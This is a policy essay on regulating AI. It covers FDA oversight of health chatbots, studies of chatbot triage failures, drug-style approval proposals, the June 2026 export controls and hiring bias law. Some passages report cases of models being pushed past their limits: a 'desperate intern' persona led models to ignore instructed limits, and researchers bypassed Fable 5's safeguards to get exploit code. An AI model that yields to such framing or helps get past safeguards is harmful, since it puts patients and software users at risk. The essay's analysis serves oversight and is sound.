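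These descriptions are not necessarily evasive, since helping someone write down questions for a doctor is different from diagnosing them, and many users want that kind of help. But users can also type "Should I go to hospital tonight?" into the same text box, and someone who has just uploaded blood tests is fairly likely to ask something similar. A separate health space also makes it harder for the developer to claim that it cannot know its users' purposes. People open it to ask about their health, so the company can test it for that use. The FDA could perhaps argue that the design shows a medical intent, but it would be relying on the less usual kind of evidence against a written disclaimer.

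### Can an instruction keep a model inside the exemption?

A developer might try to keep its model within the four criteria by including them in the model's instructions. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested this in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 instructions drawn from the FDA's guidance, then presented clinical scenarios to them several times because answers vary.

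For preventive care, every answer from both models stayed within the criteria. For emergencies that needed immediate action, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's were device-like, and adding dozens of the FDA's examples to the instructions did not solve the problem. The researchers then posed as a "desperate intern", a junior doctor in urgent need of help. GPT-4 gave a device-like diagnosis in 80% of these answers and device-like treatment advice in 68%. Llama 3 gave a device-like diagnosis in 36% and device-like treatment advice in 76%.

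The test was small and both models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. Newer models probably follow instructions better. Some single recommendations that counted as device-like under the 2022 guidance might also escape enforcement today. A device-like answer can also be the right one. If a bystander asks about a man who has collapsed, the best answer is to tell them to call an ambulance and start chest compressions, and a model that withheld that advice to stay exempt would follow the rule but harm the patient.

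Still, the experiment found an important weakness. The models broke the criteria when somebody was in a hurry and had no expert to ask, which is when independent review is least likely to happen. A limit that has to hold should therefore sit outside the model, as UpDoc's dosing algorithm does.

### What happens when the public uses the models

The usability tests for UpDoc used people like its intended patients. General chatbots do not have to pass such a test, but researchers at Oxford ran a similar one. They released the results in 2025 and published them as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026).

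Doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right answers. The 1,298 participants, members of the public in the UK, had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a next step on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group of people who used whatever they would normally use at home, often a search engine.

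Given the scenarios directly, the models on average identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right next step in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right step in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did no worse at choosing the next step and named a relevant condition more often, in 47% of cases.

The models had most of the medical knowledge, but information was lost in their conversations with users. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds or more of conversations, but many participants did not pick it out from the other suggestions. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a bleed on the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other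 was correctly told to seek emergency care.

This matters for regulation because most of the usual tests leave out the user. The researchers found that a high score on medical exam questions did not predict how well people would do with the model. Replacing the participants with simulated patients, played by another language model, also gave results that were too good.

The participants weren't ill, and a person with real pain might describe it better or worse than someone reading a scenario. All three models date from 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. The old models had enough medical knowledge, so adding more would not fix the problem, but a model that asks more questions before answering might. Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with models from late 2026.

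A newer study tests a current kind of product, but without human users. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT Health 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 answers. The product recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of emergencies overall it recommended care that was not urgent enough. For example, it told patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, it was also more likely to play down symptoms if a friend or relative in the scenario did so. The study doesn't show what real patients would have done with the advice, but it makes it hard to dismiss the Oxford results as specific to 2024.

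### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a new approach to regulating medical devices that use generative AI. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper, not guidance. It changes no policy, and the FDA left open whether it would need new legal powers. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA is considering the approach because it recognises that methods for devices with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI. In the FDA's announcement, Michelle Tarver, who heads its device centre, called the planned approach a "potential model for regulators around the world".

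#### The grid

The first idea is a grid for judging risk. One axis measures how independently the software acts, from giving information that directs nobody, such as a heart disease risk score, to giving information that directs an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how harmful it would be to rely on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, reproduces the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, although the software only supplies information. Among software that acts alone, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is lower risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

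The table shows how two hypothetical versions of a symptom checker might fit the grid. The last row is a guess because the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would need.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Possible causes of a symptom, to discuss at the next appointment | "Go to the emergency department now" or "This can wait until Monday" |
| Independence | Information that directs nobody | Information that directs an action |
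| Consequence of an error | Limited, if the appointment is soon | Severe |
| Plausible evidence | Benchmarks and a check on past cases | The same, plus a study with real patients |

Both versions could run on the same model, and version A could become version B mid-conversation if the user asks "Can it wait until Monday?" and the model answers. The FDA has recognized this problem. It would judge realistic conversations of several turns, and it treats directiveness as a matter of degree. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make a directive answer less directive.

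Version B can miss emergencies or send people to hospital unnecessarily. Suppose 10,000 people use it and 200 of them have emergencies. If it catches 95% of the emergencies, it misses 10 people. If it also sends 10% of the other 9,800 people to hospital, it causes 980 unnecessary visits, and only 190 of the 1,170 people it sends need to be there. The FDA would count both kinds of error, because a version that sent everyone to hospital would miss no emergencies but be useless.

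The grid partly addresses the problems of open-ended uses and unknown users. A reviewer can assess what a function does in a conversation without a complete list of its uses. The FDA is also considering whether to treat software for patients as riskier, because patients may be less able to check an answer, and it asks a similar question about generalist doctors who use specialist tools. Doing so would make the type of user part of the risk assessment.

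#### Competency tests and clinical confirmation

The FDA's second idea comes from how the medical profession assesses doctors. A maker would test a chatbot on a range of abilities, since nobody could test it, or a doctor, on every case that might come up. Innolitics lists ten elements, including recognising emergencies, staying within scope when a user tries to manipulate the model, admitting uncertainty, asking good follow-up questions, calculating doses, and working equally well for different accents and groups. The maker would test the finished product as patients will use it, not the model underneath. Independent experts would judge the answers, though the FDA leaves room for another language model to do so if it is independent and qualified.

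Testing chatbots with exams, as licensing boards test doctors, brings a method from professional licensing into device law. Device rules assume a bounded use, which a general-purpose chatbot lacks, and an exam addresses this by sampling abilities instead of uses. But exams work for doctors partly because a person who can pass one usually has common sense that the exam doesn't test, and has also spent years in supervised practice. A model may pass and still fail at something that looks easy. The Oxford results show the same gap between exam scores and performance in conversations with the public.

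The FDA seems aware of this, since benchmarks are only the first step. "Clinical confirmation" would follow, by one or more of five methods, listed here from the least demanding to the most:

- running the device on real patients' past data
- "shadow deployment", where the device runs during real care but nobody acts on its output
- conversations with trained actors who play patients
- review by clinicians of how it handled real cases
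- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA stresses that not every device would need a prospective study. That is reasonable for version A, but for version B most of the alternatives could miss the failure that the Oxford researchers found. In shadow deployment, patients never see the answer, so they can't misunderstand it. Trained actors know which symptoms matter and will probably mention them. To detect the failure, a maker would need to have untrained people use the product and record what they decide to do, which the Oxford team did without waiting for anyone to fall ill. If clinical confirmation includes such a test, it does much to fix the known users assumption. Otherwise, it shows a reviewer only how the device performs with ideal users.

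#### Monitoring after release

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The maker might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for gradual changes in performance. This monitoring addresses the risk that the model changes after the test, which bank validators also face. Under the FDA's concept, the premarket results would be the baseline that a modified device would have to meet again. The FDA asks separately how a device maker should detect changes that a foundation model's developer makes.

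How well sampling works depends on how the maker chooses the sample. Suppose a symptom checker has a million conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 100 of them. If clinicians review 2,000 conversations at random, the chance that they find none of the 100 is about 82%. But if all 100 are among the 20,000 conversations that mention chest pain, and the clinicians draw their 2,000 at random from that group, they can expect to find about ten. Monitoring can thus make up for weak premarket evidence if the maker already has a good idea of where the danger lies. Premarket testing is one of the main ways to get that idea, so the two are less interchangeable than the proposed trade suggests.

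The Innolitics writer, who has lobbied for such a trade since 2024, argues that a premarket study captures only one version of a model and can bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Innolitics' clients would benefit from the change, but the first point is correct. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, on an FDA law firm's blog, Lenz (2026) is more sceptical that the agency will go through with it, because in practice its device centre has been reluctant to let later data fill gaps in premarket evidence.

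Regular review by clinicians would also partly restore the auditable decision, because they would record a judgement, but only for the sampled conversations.

#### Master files and agents

Most device makers, like most banks, will rely on a model they cannot inspect. The FDA suggests a voluntary "master file", in which the model's developer would give the agency confidential information that device makers could refer to in their own submissions. Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to drug capsules. The capsule's manufacturer may not want to tell a drug company how it makes the gel, but the FDA needs to know. According to Innolitics, a file might include the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, its known failures in health care, and a commitment to give notice of updates.

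A master file would not repair any of the three assumptions directly. It would help with the underlying split between developer and deployer by letting the regulator see information that the customer cannot, which would solve a problem that banks still have. Its weakness is that filing is voluntary, and the FDA acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A large developer earns little from medical devices compared with its other products. Device makers could create an incentive by choosing suppliers that have filed, but only if enough suppliers compete for their business. The promise to announce updates is probably the most valuable item, because information about an old model does not protect a device once it runs on a newer one.

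The FDA proposes no separate system for agents, which plan and take several steps by themselves, but it asks whether they need extra evaluation because people have fewer chances to review each step. One of the ten test elements covers agents, including whether they recognise when a tool has failed and whether they stop for a person before doing something irreversible. A named person would then approve the prescription or order, which would restore an auditable decision where it matters most, although the approval is a weaker safeguard if that person has only two seconds to give it.

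### Comments on the discussion paper

RAPS's *GenAI*, from the professional society for regulatory staff, counts more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The deadline was 19 October 2026.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the idea of a grid but wants it used only to inform evidence and risk management. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks the FDA to decide first whether a function is a device, and to publish objective criteria with worked examples, since two makers might otherwise place similar products differently. These are sensible requests. The Chamber also worries that sharp boundaries on the grid would lead companies to design around the boundaries instead of the risk. It dislikes the word "competency" because it implies a human-like general ability, and prefers tests of specific tasks. Such tests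 would be easier to run but would work only for products with specific tasks, so the difficulty of assessing general-purpose chatbots would remain.

The Chamber also objects to any presumption that tools for patients are riskier. It argues that risk depends on how an output leads to clinical action and whether a qualified person reviews it first. This argument fits version A, where the doctor sees the list before anything happens. It is harder to accept for advice that people act on alone at home, since the Oxford participants did much worse than the models did by themselves. A presumption that a maker could rebut with evidence from real users would meet most of the objection.

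Groups representing doctors and hospitals focused on responsibility, arguing that the companies that make these tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is true for most doctors, who don't have time to run benchmarks. But a hospital that changes a product's instructions, or uses it on patients for whom the maker never tested it, knows something the maker doesn't, so it should probably keep some of the responsibility.

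A more basic objection, reported in Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, is that the FDA may lack authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties, as some legal experts argue. US states license doctors, and the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. RAPS's *Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI* summarises a more radical proposal by Patel and Blumenthal, whose work the FDA cites. They suggest overseeing clinical generative AI as a new form of intelligence rather than a traditional device, through something like the training, testing and lifelong supervision of clinicians. The FDA adopted their idea of competence but kept it within device law, so its version still depends on intended use.

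In *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, Reuter (2026) wrote in November that the agency plans to develop a policy. It doesn't seem to have published a draft since comments closed, and a long wait is likely. For earlier kinds of AI, the FDA issued a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Its final guidance on change control plans for AI devices came out in August 2025. In the meantime it made policy through individual decisions, and it may be doing so again with UpDoc.

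### Regulating by actual use

Covington also points out the largest gap, which is that the FDA does not explain when a generative AI function counts as a device. The grid, the tests and the monitoring would apply only to devices, so a modest symptom checker could be subject to all of them while a general chatbot with far more users is subject to none. This gives companies some incentive to offer a general product with a disclaimer.

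The obvious remedy is to regulate chatbots by how people actually use them. A company that knows millions of people ask its chatbot about symptoms can reasonably foresee that they will act on the answers. The FDA already holds that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a directive answer harmless, and it could treat a disclaimer about the whole product the same way. Some reformers would go further and require something like drug approval for AI models in general.

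A test based on actual use may have no natural limit. People also look up symptoms in encyclopaedias, search engines and library books, and few people think those should need FDA clearance. If medical questions from users were enough to make a chatbot a device, every general chatbot would be one, and its developer's cheapest response would be to refuse medical questions. That would hurt people who cannot get or afford an appointment. Free speech law would also limit the government's power to restrict general health information. In the Oxford study, people using chatbots chose the next step about as well as people using their usual sources, which is a poor result for a medical product but not clear evidence of harm compared with a search engine.

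The comparison with books gets weaker as the product becomes more personal. An encyclopaedia gives every reader the same article on chest pain, but a chatbot that has read a user's prescriptions and test results and tells them to wait until Monday is advising one patient, who has good reason to take it more seriously than an article. This suggests classifying products by what they do, rather than by the maker's disclaimer or the users' questions. General answers could stay outside the device rules, while a function that uses a person's records to tell them what to do next would be covered, whatever its label.

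Such a line would cover parts of the new consumer health products and exclude most ordinary chatbot use. It would leave a gap, because a user can paste test results into any general chatbot and ask the same question. Developers could narrow that gap by applying the same safety tests for emergencies to their general models, since people who paste in results need the same answer as people who use the health space. It is uncertain whether the FDA could adopt the line through guidance, because the statute still refers to what a product is intended for. The agency would have to argue that a company that builds such a function intends people to use it.

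## Drug-style approval before release, proposed for AI models

The FDA reviews a chatbot as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. Some reformers would drop that condition and make developers show that any powerful model is safe before release, as drug companies must for a new medicine. Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for this on a podcast in October 2026. He put the cost of satisfying the FDA at around a billion dollars per drug and thought AI should face at least a comparable hurdle, according to IT之家's *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026).

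### How drug approval works

A drug company begins with laboratory and animal tests. It then sends the FDA its plan for testing the drug on people, and may go ahead unless the agency objects within 30 days. Trials usually run in three phases:

1. Phase 1 gives the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose.
2. Phase 2 gives it to up to several hundred patients, to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has.
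3. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients, whom the researchers assign to one or the other at random.

Before phase 3, the company has to settle the indication (the condition the drug treats), the group of patients, and the endpoint (the result that will count as success). For example, it might test whether a blood-pressure drug prevents a second stroke in adults over 50 who have already had one, with the number of strokes within two years as the endpoint. The company chooses the endpoint in advance because a trial that measures twenty things will probably find one that looks good by chance.

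FDA reviewers then examine the data and can refuse approval. If they approve the drug, its label states the indication, the dose and the known risks, and the company generally may not advertise it for anything else. The whole process typically takes seven to eight years, according to Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. (Dario Amodei heads the AI company Anthropic.)

Doctors, however, may prescribe an approved drug "off label", for another condition or another kind of patient. The approved use therefore restricts the seller much more than the doctor. This works reasonably well because a trained person decides for one patient at a time and much of what the trials showed about side effects still applies.

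### Proposals to copy it

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) examined what oversight of foundation models could learn from the FDA. The FDA reviews the test plan as well as the results, a practice worth copying because it would stop developers from running many tests and reporting only the favorable ones. *Safe before sale* also calls for considering the setting in which people encounter a model, how competent its intended users are, and whether people can choose not to deal with it. These questions suit a hospital's triage tool, but the developer of a general chatbot cannot answer them.

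Others took up the idea over the following year. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) drew on the FDA's history and included a chapter on the difficulties. *Certified Safe* (2024) argued that approval for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, deserved serious consideration, but listed several steps that governments should pursue first. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) considered how well approval suits such models.

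One difficulty is defining what the agency would approve. A pill sold five years after approval contains the same molecule as the one tested in the trial. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who was about to join OpenAI, points out in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that AI companies produce many models, that the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, and that models may soon change daily or differ for each user. He would regulate the company instead of the model.

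Another objection is that approval would take too long. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar, told a G20 meeting in September 2026 that medicines and aircraft can take years to get approved, while AI companies release new models every two months, according to IANS's *US rejects 'FDA for AI' at G20* (2026). This is a strong objection to the FDA's timetable but a weaker one to approval itself, because a regulator could review a model much faster if it knew what to look for.

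### Five hundred trials

Trials would be the larger problem. A hypothetical regulator might want evidence on 50 common uses of a chatbot, such as tax questions, homework and advice on symptoms, for each of ten groups of users, such as children, people over 75 and people who speak little English. That makes 500 pairs of a use and a group, each corresponding to a drug's indication and patient group. If each pair needs a trial of 600 people, half using the chatbot and half using their usual sources, the trials would need 300,000 participants.

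Even a trial of 600 people can reliably detect an improvement only if the chatbot raises the share who get the right answer from 50% to at least about 61%. The regulator could save money by running one 600-person trial per use and including all ten groups in it, which would take 30,000 people in total. But each group would then have only 60 members, 30 with the chatbot and 30 without, and the trial would reliably detect an effect within a group only if the success rate rose from 50% to more than 80%. It would probably miss a moderate harm to older users.

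Even with all 500 trials, at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a chatbot that had no effect on anyone would appear to cause about 12 benefits and 12 harms by chance. If a developer released a new model every two months, the regulator would need 1.8 million participants a year, and most results would arrive after the developer had replaced the model.

A regulator could instead approve a chatbot for three or four uses and leave the rest off label, as with drugs. But nearly everything people do with a general chatbot would then be off label, without a doctor overseeing that use.

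### Approval for a few severe dangers

Approval could instead be limited to a few severe dangers that come from a model's abilities, leaving out uses such as homework. Wang and colleagues accept this kind of rule on models. Ordinary uses could be left to lending law, device law and other sector-specific laws.

This greatly reduces the number of tests needed. Four dangers need four sets of tests, and the regulator doesn't have to test separately for each of the ten user groups because it cares about what the most capable attacker could get from the model. Some of these tests can resemble a drug trial. Researchers could give one group of biology graduates the model and another only a search engine, then compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for making a weapon.

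But approval also needs an endpoint, a measurable outcome to judge the model by, and some dangers have none. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name, notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of AI). Khan finds no agreed method even for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Without an agreed measurement, a regulator could refuse a model but would struggle to explain what the developer should have done differently.

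Attackers also try to defeat a model's safeguards, whereas patients do not try to make a drug fail. Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 gets past the safeguards. Testers who make 5,000 attempts have about a 61% chance of seeing none succeed. If the public makes 100,000 attempts a day after release, about ten a day will succeed. An approval test cannot establish that nobody will get past the safeguards, so regulators have to consider how much a successful attacker would gain and how quickly the developer would notice.

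Khan adds that a focus on catastrophe leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and other consumer harms, which is convenient for the companies. This objection has some force because the sector rules that should cover those harms also have gaps, but it doesn't justify failing to test whether models could help people make biological weapons. Approval limited to severe dangers looks workable where testers can measure a harmful skill, as with weapons and hacking, but premature for loss of control.

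### Two developers' proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published plans for federal rules of roughly this limited kind. Amodei compares powerful models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposes imitating the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In the same essay, he complains that drug regulators will be too slow for the medicines that AI helps to discover, so he clearly does not intend the seven-to-eight-year drug approval process as the model.

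The details are in a separate document, Anthropic (2026). It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) names similar risks but would give the government much less power.

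| | Drug approval | Anthropic's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | The company may not sell until the FDA approves | The developer tests and publishes its results | A government centre evaluates the most capable models |
| Outside check | FDA reviewers | At least one independent evaluator | The same centre, plus periodic outside assessors |
| Power to refuse | Yes | Yes, in one of several possible forms | No |
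| If the check is late | The drug waits | The agency may treat a missing evaluation as a violation | The developer may release without penalty |

Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency could act if required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

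Anthropic also suggests limits on the agency, one of which would forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk. An FDA reviewer can disagree with the conclusion of a company's trial, but this agency could not. The limit would make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. It would also make the choice of evaluator decisive, so Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and perhaps assign good ones at random.

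Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The spending and revenue thresholds partly answer this accusation, because the duties would fall on Anthropic and a few large rivals. A smaller company would still face the same duties once it grew enough to meet the thresholds.

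In OpenAI's plan, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would evaluate models. CAISI could recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model. Khan observes that the strength of such a check depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up. That is a serious weakness, since Ball wrote in June that most CAISI staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the spring. Staff shortages at the FDA delay drugs, whereas a shortage at CAISI would let models go out unchecked once the deadline passed. The deadline is meant to keep an underfunded office from holding up every release, but Congress could pair it with guaranteed funding or let CAISI extend it for the riskiest models.

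### The restrictions of June 2026

Neither plan was law when the US government began using its existing powers to restrict releases. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit powerful models for a 30-day review before launch, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). Officials had not yet decided how the review would work.

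On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security partners. Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed an export licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. The department was in effect assuming that Anthropic knew who its users were. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

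The US government's directive to suspend access was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same exploit. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Most of the published technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the matter.

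#### The legal power

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers that Commerce cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these powers against every foreign person.

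It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software did not, and a bill to give it power over remote access was pending in Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a rival might train a copy on a huge number of its answers, but the essay concludes that the legal backing "appears novel and uncertain". A customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June.

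#### The result

The Commerce Department let selected US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and that the department could reimpose the restrictions.

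OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process without any legal order. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff that officials were approving access customer by customer, NBC Palm Springs reported. The public got the model on 9 July, according to Techopedia's *U.S. Government Had to Sign Off Before OpenAI Shipped GPT-5.6*. But a White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

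The delays were 18 days for Fable 5 and 13 for GPT-5.6, so the government can act much faster than the FDA. But it had no predefined endpoint. A drug company knows before its trial which result would lead to rejection, whereas Anthropic learned of the objection after release and then negotiated a remedy. Ball was too pessimistic in predicting that, without a known standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release, but Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, confirms that informal negotiation ended both restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision on Anthropic and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

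The government got a stronger filter and promises of earlier access to future models. It is less clear whether the public became safer. If eight other models could write the same exploit, shutting off this one for 18 days did little to hinder attackers, and it also took the model away from people using it to defend their systems. Ball also stresses the cost to developers, which earn back much of what they spend on a model in the few months before competitors catch up.

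Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started developing a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which would serve as something like an endpoint. It would score how much the bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon finding would probably score low on the first. A government could use such a scale to decide when to act, but it would want to test the scores itself, since the companies would be grading their own products.

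The White House finished its own testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish which models it covered (*The Many Open Questions*). Sacks told the G20 that the US would oppose an "FDA for AI", but by then developers were already seeking the government's agreement before major releases. Unlike drug companies applying to the FDA, these developers had no published standard or formal appeal.

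## Hiring bias audits and screening with language models

US employers have had a published standard for hiring bias since 1978, a ratio that they can calculate from their own hiring records and compare with a fixed threshold. New York City later used the ratio in the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. But the ratio describes one employer using one test on one set of applicants, and a recruiter using a chatbot may be working with a different employer, test and set of applicants a week later.

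### The four-fifths rule

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job, and both disproportionately excluded Black candidates. The Court held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act even if the company did not intend to discriminate, a form of liability lawyers call disparate impact.

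Seven years later, four federal agencies turned the principle into a procedure by issuing the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The guidelines, reprinted in EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2016), cover any test or other selection procedure that an employer uses as a basis for hiring, promotion or similar decisions.

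An employer keeps records of how many people of each sex and ethnic group apply and how many pass. It then calculates the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule, set out in EEOC (2024), the agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The employer then has to validate the procedure, which it can do in three ways:

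- showing that scores predict performance at work
- showing that the test is a fair sample of the job, such as a typing test for typists
- showing that the test measures a trait that matters for doing the job well

Suppose that 60 of 200 men and 33 of 150 women pass employer A's test. The rates are 30% and 22%, so the ratio is 0.73 and employer A fails. But the numbers are small, and if the test treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about one time in eleven. Under the Guidelines, the agencies may overlook a low ratio that rests on small numbers. They may also look at a longer period, or at results from elsewhere if somebody used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances". They may treat a ratio above 0.8 as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant.

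All three assumptions of a sector framework hold here. The test has a fixed purpose, and under the Guidelines, evidence that justifies a pass mark may not be enough to justify ranking people by the same scores. The employer has a list of applicants and must keep records that an investigator can inspect.

### Do federal agencies still apply it?

Federal agencies mostly no longer enforce disparate-impact law, although it remains in force. In April 2025 President Trump ordered all agencies to give its enforcement low priority, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025). That September the EEOC told its staff to close all pending charges based solely on unintentional discrimination, with limited exceptions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The workers got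 letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own. The agency also cut many of the statisticians and labour economists it would need for cases about hiring software, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

The Justice Department then challenged the Guidelines themselves. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion written for the EEOC's chair, argues that employers who fear a bad ratio will start making decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven, which threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The opinion would treat a statistical gap only as a clue to intentional discrimination. It would presume that tests are job-related and require plaintiffs to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists.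 It also objects that the Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for a study of whether scores predict performance.

The worry about race-based decisions has some basis, as New Haven shows. But Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an opinion cannot repeal a statute. The law firm K&L Gates calls the opinion nonbinding in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Releases Revised National Enforcement Plan* (2026).

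The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive part of the Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review, but no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring rules, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* describes. In July, EEOC (2026) also proposed ending the reports in which large employers break down their workforce by race and sex.

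Workers and state agencies can still sue under Title VII. Ogletree Deakins points out that rescinding the Guidelines would remove the accepted way for an employer to defend a test but leave the liability in place. That could hurt careful employers, who would have to guess what evidence a court will accept.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021) forbids employers and employment agencies to use an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect without the mayor's signature. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

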